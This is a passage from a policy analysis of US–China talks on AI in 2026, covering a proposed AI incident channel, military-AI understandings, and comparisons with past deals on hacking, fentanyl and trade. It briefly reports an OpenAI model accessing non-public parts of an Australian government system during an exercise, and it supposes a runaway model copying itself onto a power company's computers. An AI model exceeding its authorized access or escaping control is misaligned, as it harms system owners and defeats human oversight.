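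The first version is much broader than the other two. It rules out a drone finding a truck and firing on it without anyone's approval, while the others allow this unless somebody decides that attacking one truck is a major action. None of them rules out software that plans a large air campaign for a general to approve in ten seconds, because the general was involved.

China does not appear to have published the same understanding. Xinhua's account includes Xi's general remark about keeping AI under human control but nothing about military decisions. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

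Beijing's first account of Lima also left out military AI, so its omission from one Chinese readout would not prove much. But Beijing does not seem to have published a longer account of Shenzhen later, as it did after Lima. Trump may have agreed with a general remark by Xi, which Bessent then described in military terms. Or the presidents may have agreed on something more definite that Beijing prefers not to publicize, perhaps because its armed forces have not accepted it.

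The change of negotiators did not bring a firmer result. The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima sentence, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but its form is weaker. Both governments published the Lima sentence, whereas the Shenzhen understanding has no Chinese text for Chinese officers to follow.

### How far the incident channel has got

The incident channel is the best evidence that the new negotiators achieved something. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some commentators have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". But the two governments have published almost none of the details needed to run such a hotline.

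| Question | What the governments have said |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | "SI incidents" in the American text, "AI incidents" in the Chinese one, with no threshold in either |
| Who staffs the channel? | Nothing |
| How soon must a warning come? | Bessent wants prompt warnings, but there is no deadline |
| What must a warning contain? | Nothing |
| What should the other side do next? | Nothing |
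| What if a government stays silent? | Nothing |

The threshold is hard to set. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. The channel is supposed to catch this sort of behavior, but the damage was apparently slight, and the computers belonged to neither China nor the United States. An American official could reasonably decide that the incident was Australia's business, while a Chinese official could reasonably want to know that an American model had done it.

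Attacks by people using AI would be more contentious. Bessent complains that criminals or others are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. If every such attack counted as an incident, Beijing would have to keep calling Washington about models that anyone can download, and each call would sound like an admission of fault. But excluding all of these attacks would leave out the danger Bessent talks about most.

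The response to a warning matters at least as much as the warning itself. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China have neither shared criteria for giving notice nor a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, a technical accident could look like an attack.

Suppose a Chinese company loses control of a model, which copies itself onto the computers of an American power company. American engineers see an intrusion from China. If Beijing calls first, Washington has some reason to believe it was an accident. Washington would then want to know how the model works and how to remove it, and might ask to speak to the Chinese company's engineers. Beijing might suspect that the Americans were using the emergency to learn about a leading Chinese model. Without an agreed procedure, officials would have to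 settle what to share during the emergency, while the Americans wondered whether the call was a cover story.

The channel would also be awkward to staff. The officials who negotiated it work on finance and trade, but the people who answer it would need to understand computer security, and they may work for agencies that had no part in the talks.

The promise to create the channel only just counts as a concrete measure, because neither September text sets a deadline for doing so. Neither government has agreed to use the channel once it exists, or accepted a duty to warn the other.

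### What else had changed since Geneva

A fair test of the style view would change only the negotiators. The table shows how far the 2026 talks were from such a test.

| | Geneva, 2024 | Trump–Xi talks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the lead officials | A White House senior director, an acting envoy and a department head | A cabinet secretary and a vice premier |
| Presidents' meetings | One in 2023 and one in 2024 | Three by November, with a fourth planned |
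| Chip controls | Chinese officials raised them and American officials refused to negotiate | Left out of the American alert proposal |
| Trade talks | Separate from AI | Run by the same officials |
| Runaway AI | Mostly a theoretical danger | AI models had already broken into other organizations' systems |
| What the officials' meeting produced | Readouts | Readouts |
| What the next presidential meeting produced | Parallel statements on nuclear weapons | Parallel statements on a dialogue and a channel |

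The last two rows are evidence against the idea that the negotiators made the difference. In both periods, the officials' own meeting produced only separate accounts of it, and the presidents announced the agreement later, after six months in 2024 and a few days in 2026. Bessent may deserve credit for having a proposal ready when the presidents met, since the Americans seem to have brought none to Geneva. But any minister with a one-page proposal and a summit a few days away might have done as well.

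The evidence best supports the version of the style view that blames bureaucratic routine. A vice premier can get a decision from Xi far more easily than a department head can, and Beijing accepted the channel within days. But the quick acceptance could reflect rank and access, and have little to do with how trade officials negotiate. A drawback of the new arrangement is that AI now competes with tariffs and soybeans for the same officials' time. In early November, while the AI round was supposedly approaching, the US trade representative was pressing Vice Premier He for "concrete actions" on China's trade promises, according to Sedensky (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*.

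Defenders of the style view also have an argument that doesn't depend on personnel. By autumn, Beijing had obtained some of the general principles it likes to settle first. Xinhua reports that the presidents agreed to build a relationship of "constructive strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. The White House used similar language in the title of its September fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). If Chinese officials hold back specifics until they have such principles, the channel came when the style view would predict. But the same reasoning failed after Biden and Xi reaffirmed seven principles in Lima, because no work on definitions followed. It will fail again if the channel is still undefined in a year.

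### What the sequence implies for the other explanations

China still had far fewer chips than the United States and still wanted looser controls, yet it accepted an alert system that offered it nothing on chips. This is good evidence that unequal capabilities do not prevent the two governments from agreeing on procedures. It is much weaker evidence about limits, which neither government is known to have proposed. Bessent's remarks about the race suggest that he would have refused any limit that threatened the American lead.

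The two governments plainly distrusted each other throughout, but this stopped very little. The channel came after the American accusations about distillation, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after new American chip restrictions. On the day of those restrictions, a reporter asked Mao whether an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries would affect the summit. Mao criticized "closed and exclusive" circles but said the two sides were still in contact about the meeting, according to Yicai. Distrust may better explain why the two governments haven't filled in the details of the channel, since each side would learn what the other feared from a list of reportable incidents.

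The difficulty of checking compliance had almost no chance to matter. It would matter if the two sides took up Yuyuan Tantian's question about failures to report, because Washington could complain that Beijing had hidden an accident only if it learned of the accident some other way.

The timing fits domestic incentives rather well. Both public achievements, the channel and the military understanding, came out of presidential summits, where leaders want something to announce. Neither required Trump to drop his opposition to new guardrails. The step with no public result, the November round, would have been mostly technical work without the presidents present. But scheduling could also explain the lack of a result, since Bessent and He were both busy with Shenzhen that month.

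Rising concern about AI could also have led to the channel, even if the negotiators had not changed. By September 2026, US and Chinese officials had seen AI systems break into computers without authorization, so an alert system was easier to justify than in 2024. This concern and the change of negotiators both came before the agreement, so the order of events doesn't show how much each contributed.

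Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade will probably take up much of that meeting too, because the two countries' tariff truce expires in January. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could collapse too, because Beijing has put the same officials in charge of trade and AI.

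## Where the same two governments have agreed on concrete measures

Washington and Beijing have agreed on concrete measures about warships, hacking, drugs and trade, but they have not agreed to any limit on AI. Their negotiating habits probably vary little by subject, so these agreements may help show what is different about AI.

These deals are only roughly comparable to the AI talks. A preference for general principles matters little in a soybean deal, because everyone knows what a ton is, but it could matter a lot in AI talks when nobody has defined an "incident". The negotiators also varied, with soldiers, security officials and trade ministers handling these deals under three American presidents.

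Four cases are also very few. Even if only four yes-or-no features of a subject mattered, they could combine in 16 ways, and four cases could cover at most four of those combinations. All four cases also ended in agreement, so they leave out failures such as the nuclear consultations that China suspended in 2024.

### Ships, aircraft and exercises

In August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American P-8 patrol plane near Hainan Island. The two defense ministries held several rounds of negotiations and signed two memoranda within three months.

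Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities*, the United States and China agree to brief each other on new defense policies and to invite observers to exercises at least eight weeks ahead. Officers of about colonel's rank are supposed to meet every year, after exchanging lists of the notifications each side has given. All of this is voluntary, and either side can withdraw by writing to the other. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) covers encounters between warships and military aircraft and builds on rules for avoiding collisions that both countries had already accepted.

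These procedural measures are in texts that both sides signed, a firmer form than any bilateral agreement on AI has taken. Compliance is fairly easy to see, because observers know whether they were invited and pilots can film aircraft that get too close. Beijing also gained some status. Zhou (2015), an honorary fellow at the Chinese military's main research academy, wrote in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* that the encounter rules put the two militaries on a more equal level, although China's lagged well behind.

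In 2015 the two sides added annexes on air-to-air encounters and crisis communications. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), Washington's next priority was advance notice of ballistic missile launches. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) mentions further annexes but not missiles.

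The rules did not keep encounters safe. In October 2023 Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of aircraft in the two years since the fall of 2021, more than in the previous decade, according to the website of the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. The count is American, and nobody knows how many intercepts there would have been without the rules. The American commander in the region said at the time that for two and a half years Chinese commanders had ignored requests to talk, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

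Yet neither side has dropped the arrangement. Officers from both militaries met in Shanghai on November 18–20, 2026, to review how the encounter rules had worked that year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The two governments opened official talks on cybersecurity in 2013. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers for hacking American companies and a trade union, and China withdrew from the talks.

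A year later, Harold, Libicki and Cevallos (2016), in *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, asked officials, officers and scholars in Beijing what might restart the talks. Their study for RAND, an American research institute, describes the principles-first habit more clearly than any account of the AI talks. The Chinese interviewees wanted to get the broad picture right and assumed the details would follow. Almost all struggled to name anything specific China would want in return for giving up commercial hacking. Most did not think an agreement was likely, or even especially necessary.

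Four months later, Xi agreed in Washington to nearly everything the Americans had wanted. The two governments announced, in separate lists but almost the same words, that neither "will conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. Although these were parallel statements, the promise is closer to a limit than anything the two have agreed on AI, because it forbids one use of a government's hackers. The lists also set up a hotline and a twice-yearly dialogue, and named the departments that would take part. The 2026 announcement of an AI incident channel contained no such details.

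The obvious change between May and September was an American threat of sanctions. Segal and Laskai recount in *A New Old Threat* that news reports in the summer of 2015 suggested Obama was ready to sanction Chinese state companies and senior officials. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, a top Communist Party official, to negotiate. RAND adds other possible motives. Stolen designs may have been less useful than Beijing had hoped, or Xi may have wanted more control over freelance hackers.

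Hacking did fall. The American security company FireEye studied 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) reports that they had broken into 262 networks since early 2013, 182 of them American. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) puts monthly intrusions at more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), American security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its promise.

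But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise can't have started it. FireEye attributed it to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. The indictments came just before the decline, so pressure may have worked before there was a deal. A writer at Lawfare, a legal website, thought "cooperation" described this better than "coercion", because American exposure of the hackers helped Xi stop officials from misusing state resources.

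Some of the decline may not have been real. MIT Technology Review reported that many experts believed the hackers had just become quieter and more selective. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, so hackers who got better at hiding would also have lowered its count.

By 2018 several security companies were reporting new Chinese attacks on American firms. That spring the US Trade Representative's office claimed that China had broken the 2015 agreement on espionage (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency also said that China had broken it, but that attacks had still dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters.

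Segal and Laskai suggest two explanations for the return. Beijing may have always planned to continue after moving the work from noisy army units to more skilled spies in the Ministry of State Security. Or Trump's tariffs and technology restrictions may have left Beijing with little reason to keep its word.

### Chemicals used to make fentanyl

China suspended cooperation against drugs in August 2022 to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to resume it at their November 2023 meeting in Woodside, where they also promised talks on AI. In return, the United States removed a Chinese police laboratory from a trade blacklist. In September 2024, China placed legal controls on three chemicals used to make fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths.

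The promise on drugs is the closest comparison with AI, because the same two presidents made promises on both issues on the same day. Within ten months, the drug promise had led to a change in Chinese law, while the two governments had held one meeting on AI, in Geneva.

Trump added pressure in 2025 by imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, citing the fentanyl trade. That autumn he halved them as part of a wider deal. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to "halt the flow" of chemicals used to make fentanyl into the United States. In September 2026 Beijing said the two countries' police had recently solved several cases together and arrested dozens of suspects, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

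China's listing of three chemicals as controlled substances is much easier to check than the broad promise to halt the flow. The list is public, but nobody can count the shipments that slip through, and traffickers can switch to chemicals that aren't listed.

### Tariffs, soybeans and rare earths

In 2025 the two countries raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 percent. China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, also restricted exports of these metals, which are used in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce in South Korea that October. China promised to buy at least 25 million tons of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028 and to delay new controls on rare earths, Commersant reported. But the White House said that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls. Washington agreed to a one-year suspension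 of a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

In May 2026 China promised to buy another $17 billion of farm goods a year. American farm exports to China had fallen to $8.4 billion in 2025, according to ARY News' *China to buy at least $17 billion in US agricultural products annually* (2026), so official trade figures should soon show whether China keeps its promise. The consultancy Trivium China (2026) called these purchases "comparatively straightforward" and rare earths the real test. Officials could hold back rare earths by processing export licenses slowly, which would be harder to prove than a failure to buy soybeans.

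The tariff cuts have gone more slowly. China announced in May that both sides would cut some tariffs, but the White House's summary did not mention tariffs, Fortune (2026) reported. In September the presidents endorsed an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. They also extended the truce to January 10, 2027, according to Open Magazine's *US-China Extend Trade Truce* (2026). The cuts were still not final after the Shenzhen summit in November, and AsiaOne reported that they would probably not be finalized until the presidents' December meeting in Miami.

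### How AI compares

| Subject | Can each side see compliance? | Is the benefit immediate? | Did pressure come first? | Does it touch a military advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military encounters and notices | Mostly | Yes, safer crews | A near collision, but no threat of sanctions | Hardly, since patrols continue |
| Commercial hacking | Washington thought it could, Beijing doubted that it could | Yes, Beijing avoided sanctions | Yes, threatened sanctions | Hardly, since spying for national security continues |
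| Fentanyl ingredients | Laws and arrests yes, shipments no | Yes, restored police work and later lower tariffs | Not in 2023, but tariffs in 2025 | No |
| Trade and rare earths | Purchases yes, licenses partly | Yes, sales and lower tariffs | Yes, from both sides | Slightly, through rare earths |
| AI incident channel | Calls yes, unreported incidents no | Only if there is an incident | No | Hardly |
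| Limit on AI training | Only for very large projects | No, mainly a lower risk of disaster | No | Yes |

The incident channel is much like the military memoranda, which also provide for communication without restricting either side's forces, so it is not surprising that the two governments agreed on it. A limit on AI training differs from the successful cases in all four columns, so the table can't show which difference matters most.

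The hacking deal, the 2025 promise on fentanyl and the trade truces all followed pressure. Refusing would have brought penalties that the other side could lift as soon as it had a deal. Neither government has threatened to punish the other for refusing a limit on AI. Washington puts pressure on China with its chip controls, but it hasn't offered to lift them in return for a limit. Deals made under pressure may also last only as long as the pressure does. The trade truce has already needed one extension, and the two governments were publicly disputing commercial hacking again within about three years of the deal.

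The hacking deal counts against the view that unequal capabilities rule out shared rules. China accepted it despite believing that it was weaker in cyberspace, and even though the promise mainly restricted China, since Washington said that it didn't steal secrets for American companies. But none of the four deals required either side to give up a military advantage. Beijing came closest with rare earths, and by most accounts it only delayed its new controls.

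Severe distrust in 2015 and 2025 did not prevent either deal. The hacking promise also had no agreed inspectors. Harold and colleagues found that Washington believed it could catch China cheating, while Beijing doubted that it could catch the United States. One-sided detection may have been enough, because the Americans had little interest in doing what the promise banned, so China had little to lose if they secretly broke it. Under a limit on AI training, both sides would give something up, so each would need its own way to check the other's compliance.

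Domestic politics could help or hinder agreement. Soybean farmers wanted the trade truce, and the hacking promise may have helped Xi discipline hackers who were working for themselves. But even modest military measures can meet resistance. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". By mid-November disagreements inside the Trump administration had slowed the negotiations, according to the Russian magazine Profil, which cited the South China Morning Post.

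### Whether principles came first after all

Several of these deals began with general principles, as people who blame negotiating style can point out. The notification memorandum lists "mutual trust, mutual benefit, and reciprocity" before any procedure. China's 2015 list begins with a "new model of major-country relationship" and does not reach hacking until item 48. Its list from September 2026 begins with respect and fairness.

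The two governments often had trouble with details, as this view would predict. Washington did not get its missile-launch annex in 2015, and the tariff cuts were still unfinished six months after Beijing announced them. The hacking promise left it unclear whether companies that make both civilian and military products were covered, because stealing from them could count as ordinary spying.

This is a reasonable reply, but it requires conceding a lot. The 2014 memorandum contains both the principles and the procedures, so neither side had to wait for the other. If Beijing wants principles first but is satisfied with a page of them, this preference is a small obstacle whenever both governments want the measure that follows. Governments that negotiate in similar ways also commonly argue over details.

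The version of the style view that stresses bureaucratic routine fits the evidence better. In 2015 the regular talks had collapsed, and the two governments reached a deal quickly once Beijing sent an official as senior as Meng. In 2026 the incident channel likewise came after a vice premier took over. But Beijing sent Meng because sanctions were close, so the 2015 episode can't show whether a senior envoy would have achieved as much without that threat.
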